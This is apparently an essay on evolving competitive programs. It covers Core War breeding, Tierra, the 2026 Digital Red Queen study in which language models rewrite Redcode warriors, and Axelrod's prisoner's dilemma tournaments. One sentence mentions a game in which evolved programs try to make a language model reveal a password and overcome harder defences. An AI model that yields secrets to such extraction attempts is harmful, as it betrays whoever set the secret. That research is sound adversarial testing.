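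Perry also tried making warriors fight only their neighbors in the population, and found that progress was less steady. *The Garden* (Andersen, 2001) later described a faster breeding system that could handle thousands of warriors over hundreds of generations. When the warriors fought only each other, many populations never got beyond survival, and their best members just ran the same instruction over and over. Andersen explained that against weak opponents, surviving brings a large gain in points, while wins are rare and add little. Against human-written warriors, survival alone does not score well, so the population has to find a way to attack.

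The available instructions also affected the results. Redcode has optional forms of addressing that advance a pointer automatically, which shortens bombing loops. Without this feature, Andersen bred a population of 100 against itself for four days, and its best warrior scored 4.5 out of a possible 300 on a standard benchmark of 12 human-written opponents. With it, a population of 50 took three generations and less than ten minutes to produce a warrior that scored 14. Both scores are poor, since most decent human-written warriors score over 100.

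Breeding worked much better against a single target. Most of Andersen's warriors lost at least 80 per cent of their battles against Rave, an advanced human-written scanner. He then bred a population from random code to fight only Rave. The best warrior won half its battles and tied another 30 per cent. It was an exploiter whose bombing pattern matched the length of Rave's running code, and it scored only 57 on the general benchmark.

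At the Politecnico di Torino, Fulvio Corno, Ernesto Sanchez and Giovanni Squillero used Core War to improve μGP, a tool for breeding programs that test microprocessors. Their *Exploiting co-evolution and a modified island model to climb the Core War hill* (2003) found that coevolution was essential early on but could be deceptive later. It probably helps early on because random programs lose to nearly every competent opponent, so matches against each other distinguish them better. Later, a warrior can raise its score by exploiting faults that only its own population has, which doesn't help it against outsiders.

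In *On The Evolution of Corewar Warriors* (2004), Corno and his colleagues greatly improved on their earlier results with a modified island model, in which several populations evolve separately and sometimes exchange members. They introduced a new rule for migration between populations and divided the goal into partly independent sub-goals.

In August 2004, μGP produced a champion on the SAL Tiny Hill, a league that uses a memory of 800 cells instead of the usual 8,000. Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero's *Evolving Assembly Programs* names White Noise as the first machine-made warrior to lead that league, and reports that it stayed champion for nine months and beat more than 70 human-written challengers, although its code was public. A newsgroup post from the same month, LAchi's *Evolved warrior KOTH at SAL tiny!*, instead names SledgeHammer, another of the team's warriors. By then μGP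 could also incorporate existing code, so its warriors may have drawn partly on human-written code.

### Why full-size cores were harder

Bred warriors did best on the nano hill, where memory has 80 cells and warriors have at most five instructions. *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero, 2006) reports that μGP independently reproduced the structure of the reigning champion and also produced a self-modifying program with a new strategy. By November 2008, breeding had produced 23 of the 50 warriors on the hill and 40 of the 50 that had lasted longest there.

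Even a simple breeding program could compete at that size. Metcalf described one in *First Results from a New Corewar Evolver* (2009). It was written in GWBasic, an old language for home computers, and used random changes without crossover. It bred a five-instruction bomber that got onto the hill. The bomber's score had stopped improving after four hours, and Metcalf named the warrior "plateau".

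Andersen, by contrast, wrote in 2001 that no purely evolved warrior could reach even the lowest place on the standard full-size hills. One difficulty is the number of possible programs. Perry allowed warriors of up to 64 instructions, each encoded in 40 bits, which gives 2^2560 possible bit patterns at full length. Five instructions in the same encoding give 2^200. A population of 1,000 samples almost none of either space, but the smaller one contains far fewer programs that fail.

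Chance also helps more in a small memory. A bomb dropped at random into 80 cells hits a five-instruction opponent one time in 16, while in 8,000 cells it hits one time in 1,600. A clumsy bomber on the nano hill therefore wins often enough for selection to favor it. On a full-size hill, a bomber needs an efficient search or bombing pattern before it wins much.

Andersen also pointed to the structure of good warriors, whose parts depend so closely on one another and on exact timing that a random change to one part often spoils the others. A scanner, for example, gains little from code that finds an opponent unless it can also attack. Most of the evolved programs he described were bombers or replicators, which need less coordination.

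Large memories also make each test slower. In *Evolving a warrior for Rnd9* (2003), the Redcoder who kept the diary expected conventional breeding to be very slow in a tournament with 55,440 cells. The article mentions a proposal by Dave Hillis, who had written another breeding program, to evolve warriors in a small memory and then see which ones still worked in a larger one.

Breeding eventually worked on full-size hills too. Christian announced in *Evolver rules the 94nop!!!* that Machines Will Rule, a warrior bred by a player called bvowk, had entered the full-size 94nop hill in second place. Someone replied with a joke that the next step was to get the computers to produce a scanner. The larger size made breeding harder but not impossible, and more computing power and better methods probably both helped.

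### Does evolution run out of new tactics?

Critics often object that these systems produce a burst of new tactics and then stop, and breeders saw this themselves. Winston Featherly-Bean wrote in the notes to his bred warrior *Primordial Clear* that the population "became stagnated" after hundreds of millions of cycles. The warrior was competitive only against his other entry, which he had written by hand.

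Ray's results also support the objection. His companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes repeated runs that favored short programs and differed only in their random numbers. Each run reached a minimum program length and got no lower, even when Ray let it continue much longer. The minimum was 22 instructions in some runs, but 27 or 30 in others. The 22-instruction creature copied itself in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor, so the runs that stopped at 27 or 30 had missed a better program. They had reached local optima, where every small change makes a program worse even though a very different program would do better.

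However, major evolutionary change can still follow a long quiet period. In runs where length gave no advantage, creatures 80-odd instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million more, creatures about 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them.

Ray also let one run continue for 15 billion instructions. At the end, one creature copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, so it spent less time on checking and jumping back. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. The creature was only 36 instructions long but had a more complex copying loop than the ancestor. Ray did not examine the run in detail, so the intermediate steps are unknown.

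Part of the disagreement is about what "open-ended" means. Ray required evolution to produce structures the designer had not planned, and Tierra meets that standard. A stricter definition requires new kinds of structure to keep appearing indefinitely. No finite run can prove that, and many of these runs got stuck. Andersen attributed this in Core War to uniform environments and a lack of barriers between breeding populations, conditions he thought prevented arms races. The Turin team's gains from separate islands fit that explanation, although the team measured success at Core War, not whether new kinds of structure kept appearing.

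Avida, a later system that Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began in 1993, uses a different remedy. It gives each program its own memory and awards extra processor time for performing logical operations. In a 2003 experiment by Richard Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami, the most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler ones were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. Intermediate rewards can therefore help evolution produce results it otherwise wouldn't, but researchers have to choose those rewards.

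*Computational Life*, a 2024 paper by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Jyrki Alakuijala and colleagues, describes experiments that also removed the hand-written ancestor. The researchers started with random programs. They repeatedly joined two, ran the combined code, which could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves. Self-copying programs tended to appear in several programming languages, even without random mutation, and more complex interactions followed. None appeared in one very simple language, although they are possible in it. Evolution can therefore start without a designed ancestor, at least in some languages, but the experiments don't establish how long it can keep producing new tactics.

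Breeding programs against fixed opponents remains a good way to find those opponents' weaknesses. *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024) bred programs for CodeGuru, a contest similar to Core War, and they exploited faults in the human-written winners they trained against. The paper also tested a large language model, which could not write an entry that won any competition. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) instead used language models within the evolutionary process to write and revise Core War warriors.

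## Digital Red Queen: a language model evolves Core War programs

Random changes to a good warrior usually break it, which is one reason breeding worked poorly in full-size memories. In January 2026, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, published *Digital Red Queen* (DRQ), a method in which a language model makes the changes instead. A model with some knowledge of Redcode can alter several instructions together and keep the program coherent. DRQ evolves warriors in the standard memory of 8,000 cells.

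### One champion after another

DRQ starts with a single warrior, w₀. In the first round, a search produces a warrior w₁ that does well against w₀. In the second, it produces w₂, which has to do well in a battle against both w₀ and w₁, and so on. In round t, the search looks for the warrior w that maximizes

E[Fitness(w; {w₀, w₁, …, w_{t−1}})]

where E stands for the average over repeated battles with random starting positions. The winner of each round joins the opponents for later rounds, and nobody changes it again. A champion therefore never gets a chance to answer the warrior that beat it, as Tierra's hosts and parasites did. Kumar and colleagues present DRQ as a deliberately minimal version of earlier self-play methods, not as a new algorithm.

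The fitness score rewards both staying alive and outliving the others:

Fitness(wᵢ) = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ), summed over steps τ = 1 to T

N is the number of warriors, T is the number of steps in the battle, and Aᵢ(τ) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 if it is dead. At every step, the living warriors split N/T points equally.

Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one dies at step 20,000. Each step is worth 2/80,000 of a point. The two share the points for the first 20,000 steps, which gives each 0.25. The survivor then collects all the points for the remaining 60,000 steps, which adds 1.5. The final scores are 1.75 and 0.25. If both had survived to the end, each would have scored 1.

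An early kill therefore earns more points than a late one. If the loser had survived until step 60,000, the scores would have been 1.25 and 0.75, while a Core War hill would have counted both results as the same win. The points add up to N as long as any warrior is alive, so two warriors can't raise their joint score by having one give up, as handshakers do on the hills. But in a battle with many warriors, a newcomer can gain points without attacking anyone if the old champions kill each other.

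### The search inside a round

To find each new champion, DRQ uses MAP-Elites, a search method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites sorts candidates by behavior so that each competes only with others that behave similarly, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm makes all candidates compete for the same places.

DRQ's version has a grid with two axes. One is the number of processes a warrior creates during a battle, and the other is the number of different memory cells it touches. Both scales are logarithmic, so that the step from 10 processes to 100 counts as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. Each cell of the grid holds at most one warrior. The search repeats four steps:

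1. Pick a warrior at random from the grid.
2. Ask the language model to change it.
3. Run battles to measure the new version's fitness and behavior.
4. Put the new version in the cell that matches its behavior if that cell is empty or holds a warrior with lower fitness.

At the end of the round, the fittest warrior in the whole grid becomes the champion.

The grid can preserve weak programs that may develop into strong ones. A warrior containing half of a good scanner would lose to a plain bomber and disappear from an ordinary population. In the grid, it survives if no better warrior behaves the same way, and a later change may add the missing half. To test whether this mattered, the researchers put every candidate in a single cell, so that only the best warrior so far survived. The search then found markedly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

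### What the language model does

The model receives a short manual of Redcode, including its instructions and addressing modes, with a few example warriors. The researchers then ask it to write a new warrior or to change an existing one in a way that could improve its performance. They kept this part simple on purpose, and mention that a fuller method could show the model what happened in the battles.

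All the main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. In preliminary trials, larger models brought no significant improvement. This may be because the programs improve mainly through selection, or because the larger models of the time weren't much better at writing Redcode.

The model's warriors also exposed faults in the simulator. Some made numbers grow exponentially until they were enormous, and the researchers had to add code to handle these cases.

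The model never takes part in a battle, and its parameters stay fixed, so only the programs evolve. A warrior in DRQ is at most 100 Redcode instructions and can't call anything outside the simulated memory, although Jack Clark described each warrior as calling on a language model in *Import AI 440*, a newsletter on AI research. He took the experiment as a preview of a world in which millions of AI agents compete and improve under that pressure. DRQ is reasonable evidence about code that language models revise under competition, such as attack and defence software, but it tells us much less about how the models themselves would behave as competitors.

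### Specialists that beat almost everyone, one at a time

The first experiment used a single round. The researchers ran a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. They compared the results with what the model could write unaided.

| Warriors tested | Share of the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model without any search | 1.7% beaten, on average |
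| Eight such warriors | 22.1% beaten by at least one of the eight |
| All the evolved warriors together | 89.1% beaten by at least one, 96.3% beaten or tied |
| One evolved warrior | 27.9% beaten or tied, on average |

A warrior counts as "beaten" here if its opponent got a higher fitness score, even by a small margin, in one-on-one battles averaged over 20 random placements.

The low figure in the first row is unsurprising, since Redcode is rare in language models' training text. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise from 22.1 to 89.1 per cent to evolution, but some of it probably comes from making many more requests to the model. Eight attempts took eight requests, while 294 searches of 1,000 steps took about 294,000. The evolved set also contains a warrior trained against each opponent in the test, so the 89.1 per cent measures how often the search succeeded at its task, not how the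 warriors would do against opponents they were not trained against.

The last row measures that more directly. Each evolved warrior is a specialist that does well against the opponent it trained on and badly against most others. Andersen's bred warrior that beat the scanner Rave had the same weakness. A generalist is competitive against many opponents, including ones it never met in training. DRQ's later rounds are meant to produce a generalist without training on a large collection of human warriors.

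### From specialists to generalists

For the second experiment, the researchers picked 96 varied human-written warriors and started a run of many rounds from each. Depending on the version, a new warrior faced only the previous champion, the last three, or, in what they call full DRQ, the last ten. At the start of each round they put all the earlier champions into the grid so the search could build on them.

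The researchers then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors and measured each champion's generality, the share of those warriors that it beat or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds, however many past champions the runs used. The best example in the paper, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 254 of the human-written warriors and tied 14. The researchers chose it to show how good the warriors could get, so it isn't typical.

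The changing opponents may explain the rise. A trick that works against only one opponent stops helping when the opponents change every round, while a sound attack or a robust defence remains useful. The rise could also come from more searching, since a run of many rounds makes many more requests to the model than a single round does. However, a longer search against one fixed opponent would more likely produce a better specialist than a generalist, so I suspect the changing opponents account for much of the gain.

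The strength of the generalists is harder to judge. The 317 opponents came from two public code collections, and a high score against a mixed collection doesn't guarantee a place on a competitive hill. The paper reports no hill results, no scores on the 12-opponent benchmark that Andersen and other breeders used, and no comparison with an ordinary breeding program given the same computing time. A language model seems likely to produce better changes than chance would, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better.

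### Fewer cycles

Self-play can produce cycles in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and Core War's bombers, replicators and scanners make these especially likely. Kumar and colleagues counted every such cycle among the champions. Runs that used the last ten champions as opponents had 77 per cent fewer cycles than runs that used only the last one.

If every champion beat all its predecessors one-on-one, there could be no cycles, because the newest of any three would beat the other two. The remaining cycles therefore indicate that some champions did not beat every predecessor. One reason may be that the warriors trained in battles with all their opponents at once, where outlasting the others was enough, while the cycle count used one-on-one results.

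The reduction also applies only among champions from the same run. A champion that beats all the others may still lose to a type of warrior that never appeared in the run, and even the Spiral Bomber lost to 49 human-written warriors.

### Is this convergent evolution?

Separate runs that started from different warriors drifted toward similar behavior, and this result drew the most attention. The researchers compare it with convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits. Sakana AI's summary of *Digital Red Queen* gives the wings of birds and bats as an example.

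The researchers compare warriors by phenotype and genotype. A warrior's phenotype is its fitness scores against each of the 317 human-written warriors. Its genotype is its source code, which a text-embedding model turns into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Over the rounds, the phenotypes from the 96 runs became more alike but the genotypes stayed as varied as before, so the runs didn't settle on the same program.

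The paper describes the tendency toward similar behavior as weak. It doesn't appear in every run and is visible only in statistics across many runs. The fitted curve is logarithmic, so if the first ten rounds removed a certain amount of variation, removing the same amount again would take until about round 100, and removing it a third time until about round 1,000. Full convergence would take an impractical number of rounds.

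Warriors also changed less from one round to the next as a run went on. Part of this slowdown comes from the design. The second champion makes up half of the opposition when it is added, but the tenth makes up only a tenth, so the task barely changes and there is less reason for the next warrior to differ. Each round also starts with old champions in the grid, which may add to the slowdown because the search can succeed by making a small change to one of them.

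That explanation doesn't account for the growing similarity between separate runs, because programs in one run never fought champions from another. Kumar and colleagues suggest that all the runs move toward a general-purpose way of playing Core War. This is plausible, but at least two other things could contribute.

The first is that, by arithmetic alone, the results of good warriors must become more alike as they improve, even if they win in different ways. Two warriors that each beat 90 per cent of the same opponents must get the same result against at least 80 per cent of them, whereas two that each beat half may have no results in common. The phenotype records which opponents a warrior beats and by how much, not whether it wins by bombing or replicating.

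The second is that the runs all used the same language model, instructions, example warriors and grid. Birds and bats also inherited a good deal from common ancestors, but here every mutation comes from the same source, and GPT-4.1 mini may produce only a limited range of Redcode strategies. The varied source code is some evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because an embedding of the text may reflect differences in names and comments as well as in the instructions that matter. Running the same experiment with several unrelated language models would be a good test, and I would find the comparison with biology much more convincing if those runs also converged.

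### What the good warriors had in common

In the grids, warriors that created many processes usually did best, and the top ones touched relatively little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that covered more memory did better. Having many processes probably helps because an opponent must stop all of them to win. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a warrior that lives longer has more time to create processes.

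These patterns come from averaging 1,920 grids in which the warriors faced different opponents. The researchers admit that this isn't strictly justified, because a fitness of 1.5 against weak opponents isn't equivalent to 1.5 against strong ones. They offer the average as a rough guide.

Digital Red Queen also tested whether a warrior's generality can be predicted from its code without running any battles. A linear formula fitted to embeddings of the source code accounted for a little under half of the variation in generality among warriors not used in the fitting (R² was 0.461 with the larger of two embedding models and 0.442 with the smaller). That is a lot for a game in which changing one instruction can turn a winner into a loser. The formula is too inaccurate to replace battles, but it could be enough to discard hopeless candidates before spending computation on them. It may also work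 partly by recognizing families of related programs, in which case it would do worse on warriors from another source.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

Before DRQ, *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) used language models to write competing programs. In its main game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply chases a slower evader that can turn at will. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader. If it succeeds after 300, the evader scores 0.3 and the pursuer 0.7.

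The simplest version of the method keeps one program per side. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives both programs and the score, tries to improve one program, and then does the same for the other. This resembles DRQ with only the last champion as an opponent. A second version, novelty search, collects programs that differ from earlier ones, regardless of how well they play. Quality-diversity self-play combines the two by keeping an archive of programs that are both different and good.

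That archive works like MAP-Elites, except that nobody has to choose the axes. An embedding model finds the stored programs whose code is most similar to the new program's, and the language model judges whether the new one is different enough to add to the archive. If it isn't, it has to beat the most similar stored program to replace it. This lets the search find kinds of variety that the researchers hadn't thought of. But the method compares code, and DRQ's results suggest that very different code can perform in much the same way, so the archive could fill up with versions of one tactic.

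The programs in Car Tag used many known techniques. Some pursuers simulated many futures before choosing a direction, and the best evaders mostly predicted where the pursuer was heading and moved away. In a final tournament, only quality-diversity self-play had strong champions on both sides, and they matched or beat the human-designed programs. But the differences between the methods were not statistically significant, and the simplest version produced the highest-rated evader.

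Dharna and colleagues also ran a version in which the model got no feedback on how its programs performed. It still produced a good pursuer, probably because textbooks and public code contain many pursuit algorithms. In a second game, where programs were meant to make a language model reveal a password, the version without feedback failed against the harder defences that the other versions overcame. Feedback from contests seems to matter most when the model can't reproduce a solution from its training data. Core War fits that pattern, since the model's unaided warriors beat only 1.7 per cent of human-written ones.

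### Several models instead of one

A single language model may never write some kinds of programs, and then evolution can't select them. To address this, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, ran DRQ on four connected computers, each with a different model. After every round, each computer sent its champion to the others, which added it to their opponents and, if it fell in an empty cell, to their own grids.

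The comparison keeps the total number of requests to the models roughly constant. One model working alone gets 250 requests per round, and each member of a group of four gets 62. A group is either four copies of one model or four different models. The table gives the highest share of held-out human-written warriors that the champions beat or tied.

| Model | Alone | In a group of four copies | In the mixed group |
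|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 | 0.538 | 0.700 |

Every model did best in the mixed group. Splitting the work among copies of the same model helped two of them and hurt the other two, so working in parallel isn't enough by itself. But the margins are small, and the results varied a good deal between runs. Sonnet's lead of 0.025 in the mixed group is much smaller than the spread of about 0.1 around each figure. The figure for GPT-5.2 alone has no spread, which suggests a single run.

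The evidence that the models explore different parts of the grid is stronger. In the mixed group, 42 to 48 per cent of the champions that a computer received fell in cells it had not filled itself, against 9 to 35 per cent for four copies of one model. Together, the mixed group's grids filled 80.6 per cent of all cells, compared with 63.0 per cent for one model alone and 59.0 per cent for four copies.

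Donaghy and Rastogi also add up the fitness of all the warriors in the combined grid. This total, the QD-score, was 45.90 for the mixed group, 29.85 for copies and 20.46 for a single model. I would give it less weight because the highest fitness a warrior can reach equals the number of warriors in the battle, and computers in a group face extra opponents. Unless all the grids were scored against the same opponents, the totals aren't directly comparable. The paper's table also puts the mixed group ahead on this measure, but one figure caption puts the copies ahead in the final round.

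Donaghy and Rastogi conclude that diversity drives the gain. The gain could also come from weaker models benefiting from a stronger one. When Haiku's computer receives a champion that Sonnet wrote, Haiku can start from a better program than it would have written itself. Pairing each weak model with several copies of Sonnet would help separate the two explanations. Sonnet's small improvement would support the diversity explanation if it held up over more runs, because Sonnet had no stronger partner to learn from.

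These experiments are also the closest to a replication of DRQ. The solo runs used the original code with newer models and again produced warriors that matched or beat most of a set of human-written ones. Larger models did not clearly do better, since GPT-5.4-mini outperformed GPT-5.2 in the solo runs. Donaghy and Rastogi did not test whether separate runs converge, so the evidence for convergence still comes only from the original 96 starting points and one model.

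### Later uses of the same idea

Other researchers have taken up parts of the approach. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play like DRQ's looks for the most robust solution, not for all the ways to beat a given opponent. A method called GAME looks for those ways by building varied collections of solutions on both sides of a contest. So far it works only with two opponents, while DRQ can put many warriors into one battle. GAME's collections would be more useful than one good generalist for finding every weakness in a defence.

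Core War is now also used to compare language models directly. *CodeClash* (2025) includes it among its programming contests, and the 2026 news on *What is Core War?* lists ModelWar, an online arena where AI agents submit warriors and challenge each other.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, adds new champions to the pool of opponents much as DRQ does. It also gives more weight to the opponents a program does worst against, to help the search get past plateaus, and runs longer evaluations so that a few lucky games don't decide which program survives. The language model's changes introduced tactics that the starting programs lacked, including looking several moves ahead and adjusting the path of an interception. One of the evolved programs came third in simulation at the MCTF competition of AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems,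 and first in the round-robin on physical hardware.

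## The iterated prisoner's dilemma: tournaments that cooperative programs won

Two warriors in Core War have almost nothing to offer each other, so neither gains much by not attacking. The iterated prisoner's dilemma gives programs a reason to cooperate. The same two players meet round after round and remember what happened, so a player that defects now can score less later. The payoffs in each round are as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the other.

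Repeating the game isn't enough by itself to give players a reason to cooperate. If both know that round 200 is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, because there are no later rounds in which to reward or punish the other. That removes the reason to cooperate in round 199, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. This reasoning doesn't apply when the players can't tell which round will be the last.

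No strategy in the iterated game is best against every opponent. The best reply to a program that always defects is to defect every time, but in a long game, the best reply to a program that cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever is never to defect.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited game theorists to submit programs for a computer tournament. He reported the results in an article, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and later in a book, *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Each of the fourteen entries played a 200-round game against every other entry, a copy of itself and RANDOM, which chose its moves by chance. Axelrod ran the round robin five times and ranked the programs by average points per game. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 points each in a game,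 and two that always defected would score 200 each.

Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the simplest program, Tit for Tat. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won with an average of 504 points.

Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, except possibly in the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, averaging between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended mostly on their scores against programs that were not nice.

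Tit for Tat can't outscore any opponent. Each of its defections answers an earlier one, so it never defects more often than the other player. A player who defects alone gains 5 points on the other, and the gap doesn't change when both make the same move. Tit for Tat therefore finishes level, or 5 points behind if the opponent defects in the final round.

Winning individual games can matter little to a program's final ranking, as JOSS's results show. JOSS plays like Tit for Tat, except that it defects 10 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every pairing. Its text credits another program with the most wins, but by the scores in its table, JOSS outscored 12 of its 14 opponents and tied with the other two. JOSS still came twelfth, with an average of 304 points, because both sides scored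 poorly in most of its games.

Axelrod then sent out his analysis and invited entries for a second tournament. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports on this tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries, many from computer hobbyists. This time the players did not know how long a game would last. Axelrod had drawn five lengths at random, between 63 and 308 rounds, and used the same five for every pair. Anyone could have submitted Tit for Tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again.

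After the first tournament, some entrants concluded that they should be more forgiving. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won that tournament with an average of 532 points if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Other entrants had written programs to exploit forgiveness. One of them, TESTER, defects in the first round. If the opponent retaliates, TESTER cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise, it soon starts defecting every other round. Because TESTER never defects twice in a row against Tit for Two Tats, Tit for Two Tats keeps cooperating and averages 1.5 points a round while TESTER gets 4. TESTER itself came only 46th, because too many other programs retaliated.

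Axelrod also simulated a series of later tournaments, or generations, in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. The one program in the top 15 that wasn't nice, HARRINGTON, spread for about 200 generations. By then the weak programs it exploited were disappearing, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too. Tit for Tat was then the most common program, and its share was still growing. The simulation never introduced new programs.

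### How much the future has to matter

Whether a player gains by defecting against Tit for Tat depends on how much later rounds count. Let w be the weight of the next round relative to the current one. It may be below 1 because the player cares less about later points, because the game might end, or both. With w = 0.9, the next round counts 0.9 times as much as the current one, and the round after that 0.81 times as much.

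Tit for Tat remembers only one move, so at any moment it is about to do one of two things, cooperate or defect. An opponent's best plan is a fixed answer to each. That leaves only three patterns to compare, with these total scores:

- Always cooperate: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- Always defect: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)
- Alternate, defecting first: 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²)

Against Tit for Tat, cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, or w ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternating between defection and cooperation when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. Both conditions hold when w is at least 2/3, so no strategy then does better against Tit for Tat than cooperating. If w is the chance of another round, a game at that threshold lasts three rounds on average. In Axelrod's second tournament, the intended value of w was 0.99654.

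The same calculation explains why cooperation can fail to start. If everyone else always defects, a single Tit for Tat player loses a little in its first round with each opponent and never makes it up. With w = 0.9, it scores 9 in each game, while the defectors score 10 with each other. But two Tit for Tat players score 30 each when they meet. If a Tit for Tat player plays a share p of its games against others of its kind, its average score is 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 when p is above 1/21. A small group of Tit for Tat players can therefore outscore a large population of defectors if they play at least about 5 per cent of their games with each other.

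### One mistake and its echo

In the games described so far, every move has come out as the player intended. The table below shows two Tit for Tat players, A and B, in a game where A defects by mistake in round 3. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | C | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C | D | C |
| **B** | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |

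B responds to the mistake by defecting in round 4. A cooperates in that round but defects in round 5 in response to B's defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting. Each scores 21 over the eight rounds instead of 24. If A mistakenly defects again in round 8, both players defect in that round and every later one until another mistake breaks the pattern.

One of the games between Tit for Tat and JOSS went similarly. JOSS first defected unprovoked in round 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. After JOSS made a second unprovoked defection in round 25, both defected for the rest of the game. JOSS won by 241 points to 236, when steady cooperation would have given each player 600.

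If mistakes are rare but the game is very long, two Tit for Tat players spend a quarter of their time both cooperating, a quarter both defecting and half taking turns defecting. They average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

Generous Tit for Tat recovers from a mistaken defection by sometimes ignoring defections. Suppose players A and B each have a one-in-three chance of ignoring any defection. If A defects by mistake and B ignores it, cooperation resumes at once. If B retaliates, A may ignore that in turn. On average, cooperation resumes after two retaliations.

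The one-in-three rate is also the most forgiveness that these payoffs allow when future rounds count almost as much as the current one. A player who defects once gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. If it then cooperates and the opponent retaliates, it gets 0 instead of 3. With a two-in-three chance of retaliation, the expected loss is also 2, so the defection gains nothing on average. With any more forgiveness, occasional defection would raise a player's average score.

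Another strategy, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. When one of two such players defects by mistake, it scores 5 and defects again, while the other scores 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 and return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. Against a program that always defects, however, this strategy cooperates every other round and scores 0 each time.

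Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive the other's last move, and Tit for Tat still won. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament's programs with 1 per cent of moves reversed at random, and Tit for Tat fell behind several programs that had originally finished below it. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent for Tit for Tat. Both kinds of error set off the same kind of back-and-forth retaliation, so the second tournament's larger and more varied field probably explains most of the difference. The comparison is also a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written their programs to handle errors if the rules had included them.

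### Would Tit for Tat win again?

Knight and colleagues recovered the original Fortran code of the second tournament's programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31 per cent. With different random numbers, Axelrod might have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 rounds whether the opponent seems random or hostile. Champion, the runner-up in 1980, dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had corrected a fault in its code, a variable that was never reset between games, and nobody knows whether that fault affected the 1980 result.

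The field suited Tit for Tat because the programs in it cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average, partly because many authors had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that would get along with its winner. Knight and colleagues then ran nearly 79 million tournaments, adding every set of one to four programs from a library of 209 later strategies. Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of these tournaments, depending on how many programs the researchers added.

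It lost its lead when the whole library entered a tournament of 272 strategies. Most of the leading programs had learned their tactics through evolutionary algorithms or a related search method. Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the 1980 entries. The leaders cooperated with each other and exploited weaker programs. Axelrod had advised players not to envy an opponent's score, but Knight and colleagues found that the new leaders fit different principles, including being a little envious, being clever and adapting to how cooperative the field is.

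Which program wins also depends on the format of the contest. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and the top scorer in each group went on to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, Tit for Tat won only 11 per cent of the finals. An entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent, and another nice program, listed as S&R, won 25 per cent.

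This is weaker evidence against reciprocity than it sounds. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 per cent of the finals, so the new format changed which nice program won but not the advantage of being nice. The change seems to come largely from the last two rounds. Against Tit for Tat, the Tideman and Chieruzzi program scored 600 to Tit for Tat's 595, the scores they would get if both cooperated for 198 rounds, only the Tideman and Chieruzzi program defected in round 199, and both defected in round 200. Compared with full cooperation, the late defection gained the program nothing but lowered a rival's score by 5 points, which can decide a close final. It also depends on knowing when the game will end, and the players in the second tournament did not know that.

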